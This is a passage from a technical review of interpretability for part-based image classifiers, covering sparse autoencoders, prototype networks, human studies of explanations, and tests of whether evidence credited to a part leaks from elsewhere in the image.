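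Both the matching score and the editing score clearly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, which three older measures did not do reliably. But the SAEs' agreement with people was limited. On birds, every kind of SAE matched the labels much worse than linear probes on the same CLIP vectors did, so much of the information was in the vectors but did not have its own SAE features.

A good match also didn't guarantee the right response to an edit. With the TopK SAE on birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features, so there are more chances that one happens to fit the labels. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate-sized dictionaries, though the best size varied with the SAE, the backbone and the dataset.

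They also checked the features matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave unchanged. These features changed in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. The rate for birds is substantial, though Klotz and colleagues call these rates low and imperfect edits may explain some of the changes. Because the SAEs received one vector per image, the study can't show which part of the image a feature responded to. It measures whether features match named attributes, which doesn't establish that they match named parts.

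### Similar to the network, different to people

A prototype explanation relies on a person accepting that one patch looks like another. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can score two patches as similar when people see them as different, and as different when people see them as similar.

In their first experiment, they made tiny changes to a bird photograph so that a prototype of a head would match the bird's stomach better than its head. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. The network had to classify the bird correctly at the start. They tried this for the five most active prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if it worked for at least one of the five. It succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one backbone and 93%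 with another.

Someone has to design such noise deliberately, and most networks are vulnerable to it. Training on noisy images lowered the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half of the 200 bird species, as might happen if photographs came from two sources. The compression leaves marks that are hard to see. One network was 80.2% accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but 44.8% accurate on the original test images. Only the images of half the species differed between the two tests, so if each half had about the same number of images, accuracy on the affected species fell by about 71 percentage points.

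In the published examples, a prototype matched a patch strongly when the photograph was compressed and much less strongly when it wasn't, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. The explanations still showed patches of birds, so a reader would have seen a reasonable match between two bird parts and learned nothing about the compression. When the researchers randomly compressed half of the training images of every species, the matches were steadier, and accuracy was 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without.

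### What people make of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on people who were not bird experts. It comprised 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a network's prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%.

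In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without the species names, and tried to choose the correct one. For photographs that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The success rate was 71.2% with GradCAM, a heatmap method that marks important regions without identifying parts. But Kim and colleagues had to greatly simplify the prototype explanations. A ProtoTree decision can take ten steps, and participants made only the last two.

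Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement, but neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten ranks, so the ratings and ProtoPNet's scores may agree moderately, but the study was too small to confirm this.

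Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a scale. They gave workers simpler choices instead, and compared six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring patches without classifying anything. In one experiment, workers saw two prototypes with the important region outlined and chose the better one, both or neither. In another, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, and chose the pair with the more similar regions, both or neither.

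| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

People can therefore find a prototype clear and still not see why it matches a new image. The second column would be easier to interpret with a human baseline. Davoodi and colleagues don't report how often workers would call two regions similar if a person had cropped the same part from both photographs, and that rate may be well below 100%.

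The results in the first column also depend on the question people were asked. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people whether prototypes were useful for identifying an object's class. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as totally useful. A clearly outlined ear is an acceptable part of a cat, but it may not help people identify the animal.

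In a last experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes and asked which class the network had chosen. Workers were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so a worker could look for the number that appeared most often near the top without comparing any birds. This may explain why workers did so well with ProtoPNet despite the low similarity ratings. The experiment shows that people can follow how the network adds up its evidence, but not whether they understand the evidence itself. It also included only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

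### Human parts or the network's own

Researchers can respond to these mismatches by training networks to use the parts people name. Labels provide information that, by Locatello's theorem, unlabelled images may lack, and anyone can check whether a region labelled "wheel" covers a wheel. Using these parts need not reduce accuracy. The part-based classifier of Sitawarin and colleagues was more accurate than an equally robust ordinary network.

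An explanation can name parts correctly and still be wrong about how the network reached its prediction. A label controls where a region lies, but the network can still use anything inside it. If photographs of one species were compressed, a network trained on human outlines could mark the bird's head perfectly and still identify the species from compression marks inside the outline. A familiar name like "head" would make this error harder to notice. Kim and colleagues cite a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which classify images from a layer trained to predict named concepts. Earlier research found that what this layer learned did not correspond to the real concepts. Participants in HIVE said that a network without explanations would have to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it, even though the explanations had persuaded them that many wrong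 predictions were correct.

The alternative is to accept the network's own parts and teach people to recognise them. This makes most sense where the network may have found something people have not. Hoffmann and colleagues mention medical imaging, where a researcher might hope to learn about a disease from a network's decisions. Forcing the network to use parts people already name could remove the pattern that made the network worth studying. People can learn some unfamiliar parts from examples, as participants did with many of DisParQ's concepts.

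Matching a region is easier than understanding what the network responds to, and people overestimate how much they understand. In HIVE, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they saw their scores. There may also be too many parts to learn. A person could learn a few unfamiliar parts that matter in many decisions, but not thousands, and ProtoPNet's bird network has 2,000 prototypes. In the study by Klotz and colleagues, even a named attribute often corresponded to several SAE features.

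Both approaches need tests that check more than whether people can name the parts. For a network trained on human parts, researchers could keep every part visible and change something the part names don't describe, such as compression or lighting. If the network's answer changes, it uses evidence that the names leave out. For unfamiliar parts, researchers could teach people to recognize the parts from examples, then have them predict how the network will respond to edited photographs, including some it gets wrong. If these people predict no better than people who have only seen the network's past answers, learning the parts has not helped them understand the network.

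## Whether the evidence credited to a part comes from that part

Attention and large receptive fields mix information across an image, so the features inside a region that exactly covers a bird's head can carry information about the wings, the tail or the branch behind. If those features contribute most to a classifier's answer, some of the evidence credited to the head may come from elsewhere in the image.

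Features are local if they depend only on the pixels of the part where they lie. Leakage occurs when the features on one part carry information about the rest of the image. ProtoPNet and PDiscoFormer compare or average features from a late layer, so their explanations are accurate only if those features are local.

### A test with an airliner and a mug

Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, expressed locality as an equation. Let $X$ be an image, $m$ a mask that is 1 on the pixels of one object and 0 elsewhere, and $\phi$ the network up to some layer. The features pass the test if

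$$\phi(m \cdot X) = p(m) \cdot \phi(X),$$

where $p(m)$ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature map. On the left, the researcher erases everything but the object and then runs the network. On the right, the researcher runs the network on the whole image and erases the other features afterwards.

In an ordinary VGG network, the features inside an object's outline can depend on pixels outside it. Vicarious' *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017) shows this with a coffee mug sliding towards an airliner. The features inside the airliner's outline change as the mug approaches, although the airliner's own pixels stay the same.

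No useful network could pass the test for every possible mask. A mask can keep a single pixel, and a network that passed for all such masks would have to compute each feature from one pixel, which isn't enough to detect an edge. So someone has to decide which regions count as units. Stone and colleagues chose whole objects, and Vicarious suggests the same idea would work for parts.

Stone and colleagues also turned the equation into a training loss. One copy of a network receives the whole image, a second copy with the same weights receives a single object on a blank background, and the loss penalises differences between their features. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, this raised mean average precision to 0.660, compared with 0.389 for the best ordinary network. When they pasted the objects into unrelated photographs, the scores fell to 0.256 for the network trained with the loss and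 0.144 for the ordinary one, which are 39% and 37% of the original scores. If the loss had made the features depend on the object alone, the first network's score should have fallen much less, so most of the improvement probably has some other cause.

### Predicting the head from the wing

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, looked for leakage between parts of the same object. They used attributes that belong to a known part, such as the shape of a bird's bill or whether a person is smiling. They took regions from PDiscoFormer and fitted a linear probe on each region's features to predict every attribute. If features are local, head features should predict head attributes much better than wing features do.

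Part specificity measures this difference. For a labelled part $g$, let $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ be the discovered regions that match it and $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ the remaining regions. Then

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^+} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^-} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k,$$

where $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision with which region $k$ predicts the attributes of part $g$. The final score is the average over all parts.

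A low score can occur without leakage, because attributes of different parts often go together. A bird with black wings usually has a black head, so even perfectly local wing features would predict the head's colour fairly well. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the score in two ways. In late masking, they run the backbone on the whole image and then average the tokens in each region. In early masking, patches can exchange information only with others in the same region, from the first layer onwards, so the wing features can predict the head's attributes only from the wing's own pixels.

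Suppose that with late masking, the head region predicts head attributes with a precision of 0.60 and the wing region predicts them with a precision of 0.57, which gives a specificity of 0.03. With early masking, the precisions are 0.58 and 0.48, so the specificity is 0.10. Early masking leaves only the wing's own pixels, so the 0.09 drop in the wing's precision suggests that there was leakage with late masking.

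The table gives some of their results for birds (CUB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). MAE is a transformer trained to fill in missing image patches.

| Backbone | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
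| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised specificity in all seven backbones that Aniraj and colleagues tested both ways. On birds, the increase ranged from 1.2-fold for MAE to 3.7-fold for DINOv3. They describe it as around threefold, but only DINOv3 exceeded three. On faces, it ranged from about 4-fold to 15-fold. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the attributes, since the colours of a bird's head and wings are more closely related than a person's hat and smile. MAE's small increase on birds could mean that it leaks little there, or that its features for an isolated region are so poor that even the correct region predicts its own attributes badly.

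Chest X-rays required another measure, because a condition can appear in different places. The measure was how often the region that most strongly predicted a condition overlapped at all with the area that radiologists had outlined. Early masking raised this share from 53% to 62% with RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, and from 49% to 57% with DINOv3. The results for single conditions are uneven. With RAD-DINO, the share rose from 40% to 90% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. All six published pneumothorax figures are multiples of 10%, as they would be with only ten X-rays, so the largest rise may come from five images.

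### Discovering parts without leakage

Leakage also affects which parts a method finds. If the features on a small patch of a bird's head already carry information about the whole head, training on attributes does not push the method to extend the region beyond that patch.

Aniraj and colleagues tried to prevent this with a two-stage model. The first stage uses a frozen backbone to divide the object into regions. The second stage, another transformer, processes each region separately and predicts the attributes from it. This stage needs hard (all-or-nothing) assignments of patches to regions, since even a small share of a neighbouring patch would let information through. But hard assignments block the gradients that would improve the first stage. The model therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes predictions with hard assignments but learns from the gradients of soft ones.

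Compared with the first stage alone, this raised the ARI (out of 100) between discovered parts and labelled points from 50.3 to 73.9 on birds and from 49.5 to 97.5 on faces. The test favours the method, because the attribute labels already contain information about parts, and the face score uses only the eyes, nose and mouth. On X-rays, the share of overlaps rose from 58% to 76%. However, the straight-through version also produces the largest regions, and because any overlap counts, larger regions would score higher even if the model used them no better.

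Isolation reduces accuracy. The table compares predictions from the first stage alone with those from the two-stage model. The X-ray column uses AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that an image with the condition scores higher than one without it.

| Prediction from | Birds (mAP) | Faces (mAP) | X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image features, one stage | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated regions only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
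| Both stages added together | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Using isolated regions prevents leakage but scores 81.0, and it can't guarantee that the chosen region is the correct one. The combined model scores 88.4 by adding back the first stage's features and whatever has leaked into them. No model in the table provides both higher accuracy and a guarantee that the diagnosis comes from the correct anatomical region, although Aniraj and colleagues conclude that a hospital could have both. The two-stage model is also slower, processing 143 images per second instead of 310.

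### Auditing whole classifiers

Tomczyk and colleagues use isolation to audit trained classifiers. For each region that a classifier credits, they remove all other patches from the token sequence before the first layer. They test the classifier with its weights unchanged, then again after retraining its last blocks and final layer on isolated regions. The table shows percentage accuracy on birds.

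| Method | Original | Isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Part prototypes on pretrained features | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

SOP (short for sum-of-parts) already encodes groups of features separately, and it loses only 5 points. The other methods lose between 33 and 82.

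Two further measures work on pixels. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that the classifier credits to region $n$ in image $x$. Let $x_n$ be the image with every other region removed, and $x_{-n}$ the image with only region $n$ removed. Then

$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_n) - e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}, \qquad \text{retained} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}.$$

Suppose a classifier credits a bird's head, wing and tail as follows.

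| Region | Evidence in the full image | With the region alone | With the region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tail | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The evidence in the full image totals 8 units. Conflation is $(2 + 0 + 0.5)/8 \approx 31\%$, and retained evidence is $(3 + 1 + 1)/8 = 62.5\%$. The classifier still assigns the head 3 of its original 4 units after the head is removed.

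Conflation was between 8% and 52% for the five part and prototype methods, depending on the method and on whether mean colour, blur or noise replaced the missing pixels. Retained evidence was between 62% and 108%, so in one case the evidence credited to the parts increased after they were removed. For SOP, conflation was about 2% and retained evidence was about 12% to 20%.

A classifier can have high retained evidence without information leaking between parts. If it credited 3 units of evidence to the wing whatever the image contained, its conflation would be zero and its retained evidence 100%. This may partly explain ProtoViT's 10% conflation and 83% retained evidence under mean colour. If so, ProtoViT's explanations would still be misleading, because its evidence would hardly respond to the image.

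### What a loss of accuracy can prove

Tomczyk and colleagues infer from the drop in accuracy that these classifiers depend on evidence missing from their explanations. Leakage would cause such a drop, but so would unfamiliar input. The classifiers' final layers were trained on whole photographs, and the features of a lone wing may be unlike any they received.

PDiscoFormer gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. On birds, isolation lowers its accuracy by 32.9 points and retraining recovers 29.2 of them, so the isolated parts contain nearly all the information needed to identify the birds. On cars, the retrained version reaches 88.1%, up from the original's 85.6%. Isolation can't add information, so the retraining itself must have helped. Measuring the effect of isolation alone requires retraining the same classifier in the same way with full attention. Tomczyk and colleagues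 make that comparison for their own classifier and find that isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on birds, 1.7 on cars and 3.1 on aircraft.

But the recovery doesn't show that the original PDiscoFormer used local evidence. A network can ignore the markings on a wing while leaked information makes them unnecessary, then learn to use them once isolation removes that information. The retrained network shows what the parts contain, but the original might still have relied on leakage for much of its accuracy.

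ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT recover much less, possibly because their regions contain too little to identify a species. ProtoViT reaches 44.8% when given regions from Tomczyk and colleagues' classifier instead of its own. They cite this as evidence that their procedure didn't cause the collapse, and it does make a faulty test setup unlikely. But it also shows that the size of the loss depends heavily on which regions are used.

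The result also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the image. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out pixels distorts a network's predictions, and dropping tokens from a transformer largely avoids this. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped, but that ResNet-50 mistakes for other plausible objects. The isolation audit uses the safer method, dropping tokens, but keeping only a wing removes far more of the image than dropping a few patches. The two pixel measures replace pixels, so they are more prone to this distortion.

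The most convincing pixel result compares two versions of Tomczyk's own classifier on the same parts, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour in both cases. The version with full attention has 20% conflation and retains 86% of its evidence, while the isolated version has 0% conflation and retains 6%. Unfamiliar images can't easily explain the difference, because both versions received the same images.

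Another approach leaves the image nearly intact. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests whether changes outside a prototype's highlighted region alter its activation. *ProtoQuant* (2026), which uses this benchmark, describes the changes as adversarial and confined to pixels outside the region. One of the benchmark's scores counts how many prototypes of other classes become more active than the original one. Because the changes are designed to disturb the network, the benchmark can show that outside pixels can affect a prototype's activation, but not how much they do so in ordinary photographs.

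### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) trained networks on images with missing parts, so that removing a part during the test would not produce unfamiliar input. Their birds are computer-generated. Each has one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allows $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 9 \times 6 = 2{,}592$ combinations, and they chose 50 of these as species. The program can draw the same bird without its beak and fill in whatever lies behind it. For training, they removed up to five random parts per image from half the images and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct.

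To find out how important each part is, they remove it and record how far the score for the correct species falls. They then compare this with the importance that an explanation assigns to each part. The single-deletion score is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between claimed and measured importance in image $n$. A score of 0.5 means no relation. ProtoPNet scored 0.24, an average correlation of −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse.

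That result came from a programming error. When Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) corrected the published code in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, ProtoPNet's single-deletion score rose to 0.75. Using the network's detailed similarity maps instead of rectangles drawn around matching areas raised it to 0.83. BagNet, which had the best overall explanation score in the original study, scored 0.76 on single deletion. The changes therefore moved ProtoPNet from the bottom of the comparison to about the top on this measure.

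Hesse and colleagues also checked whether the image patches ProtoPNet matched to prototypes shared a part with them. Of 1,000 patches in test images, only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. About 26% touched no part of a bird at all, and 18.5% contained four or five different parts. Opłatek and colleagues show an example in which the rectangle covers almost the whole bird but the similarity map does not, so rectangles may account for some of these poor matches.

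Removing one part at a time scores the parts as if the network processed each one separately, a limitation Hesse and colleagues acknowledge by putting "ground truth" in quotation marks. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing just one changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero, although removing both would make the bird unrecognisable to the network.

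### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk's classifier, IsoPartFormer, learns to classify from isolated parts. It divides each object into six parts without part labels, and DINOv2 encodes each part from its own patches. Parts can exchange information only in pairs, called edges, and six parts have 15 possible edges. Within an edge, the tokens of the two parts pass together through the last few blocks of the network. For every class, the network learns one prototype for each part and one for each edge.

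Let $f_k$ describe part $k$ and $f_{uv}$ describe the pair $u,v$, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the prototypes. The score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes 0 and any mismatch lowers the score.

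Suppose the network compares a photograph with two species of sparrow that have the same wings. The head covers a quarter of the bird and the wings cover the rest, with $s = 20$ and $s' = 10$.

| Term | Similarity to species A | Similarity to species B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Wings | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
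| Head and wings together | 0.85 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | −5.0 | −7.5 | 2.5 |

Species A wins by 2.5, and the explanation accounts for all of it. The head supplies 1.5 and the pair supplies 1.0.

Tomczyk and colleagues say that each term depends only on the patches credited to it. This is nearly true, but the network computes part boundaries from ordinary DINOv2 features, which attention has already mixed across patches, and the weight $w_k$ depends on the size of the whole object. A swap test suggests that these routes let in little information from the rest of the image. When they replaced one part with the same part from an image of another class, the terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. On the datasets of similar categories, the swapped-in part's evidence pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the old class in at most 0.5%.

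The edges also aren't spatial relations. Before encoding a part, the network shifts its position codes to put the part at the centre of the grid. An edge therefore receives no direct information about the parts' relative positions, which distinguish Biederman's bucket from his cup.

On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, the next highest. IsoPartFormer adds up a separate term for each part, so removing one part leaves the other terms unchanged, which makes a high correlation likely. The design is meant to make explanations predictable, so this is a success, but it doesn't show that the design makes birds easier to recognise. Encoding parts separately isn't enough to produce a high correlation, since SOP has almost no conflation but its correlation was only 0.04.

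During part discovery, the method also divides the six parts into 16 nested subparts. NMI was higher with this step than without it (68.6 versus 60.0), as was ARI (51.0 versus 31.5). Learning the same number of parts without nesting gave only 60.4 and 35.0, so the nesting accounts for most of the gain. The subparts improve how the method divides a bird, but the classifier uses only the six larger parts, so the explanations never show that a beak contributed to a head.

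Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 33 people. Participants saw explanations and tried to pick the bird's true species from four candidates and to predict the classifier's choice.

| Explanation | True species picked | Classifier's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

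These percentages fit 99 answers per method, or three per person. If that is the count, IsoPartFormer beat the heatmap at identifying species by 43 answers to 40. The only significant difference that Tomczyk and colleagues report is with PDiscoFormer ($p = 0.02$).

The studies by Aniraj and Tomczyk are both preprints, and in each, the same team measured the leakage and designed the remedy. Both teams promise to release their code. Outsiders found the error in FunnyBirds only after its code was public, and correcting it reversed the finding about ProtoPNet.

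### When a part's features should depend on the whole

The features on a wheel can legitimately carry information about the bicycle, because a wheel is a front wheel only in relation to the rest of the bicycle. Similarly, Hinton's circular eye is a left eye only in relation to the face. Context also helps recognition. Isolation lowered the precision of face attributes by 8.5 points. Stone's training against context improved the recognition of large objects by 25 points but of small ones by only 3, probably because small objects are harder to identify without their surroundings.

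Aniraj and colleagues call the accuracy that comes from leakage artificial and attribute it to shortcuts. This is right in some cases, such as their example of chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that detects the tube will do well on patients who have already been treated and may miss those who haven't. But a radiologist who compares both lungs before judging one also uses information from outside the affected area, and nobody would call that a shortcut. Isolation removes both kinds of context, so it can't distinguish a misleading cue from a useful comparison.

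A more consistent objection is that the explanation can be wrong about where the evidence came from. If a classifier credits 4 units of evidence to a bird's head but 2 of them came from the wings, the explanation is wrong even if the classification is right and the connection between head and wings is real. The remedy could be to change which parts get credit for the evidence instead of removing the evidence. IsoPartFormer's edges credit evidence to pairs of parts, although they can't divide the credit within a pair.

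A part-whole tree requires some context from outside the part. In GLOM, the bicycle vector at the front hub is useful only if it draws on the frame, the saddle and the other wheel. A locality test for such a network would therefore have to treat the levels differently. Removing the saddle should leave the wheel vector at the hub almost unchanged, but it could reasonably change the bicycle vector at the same location.
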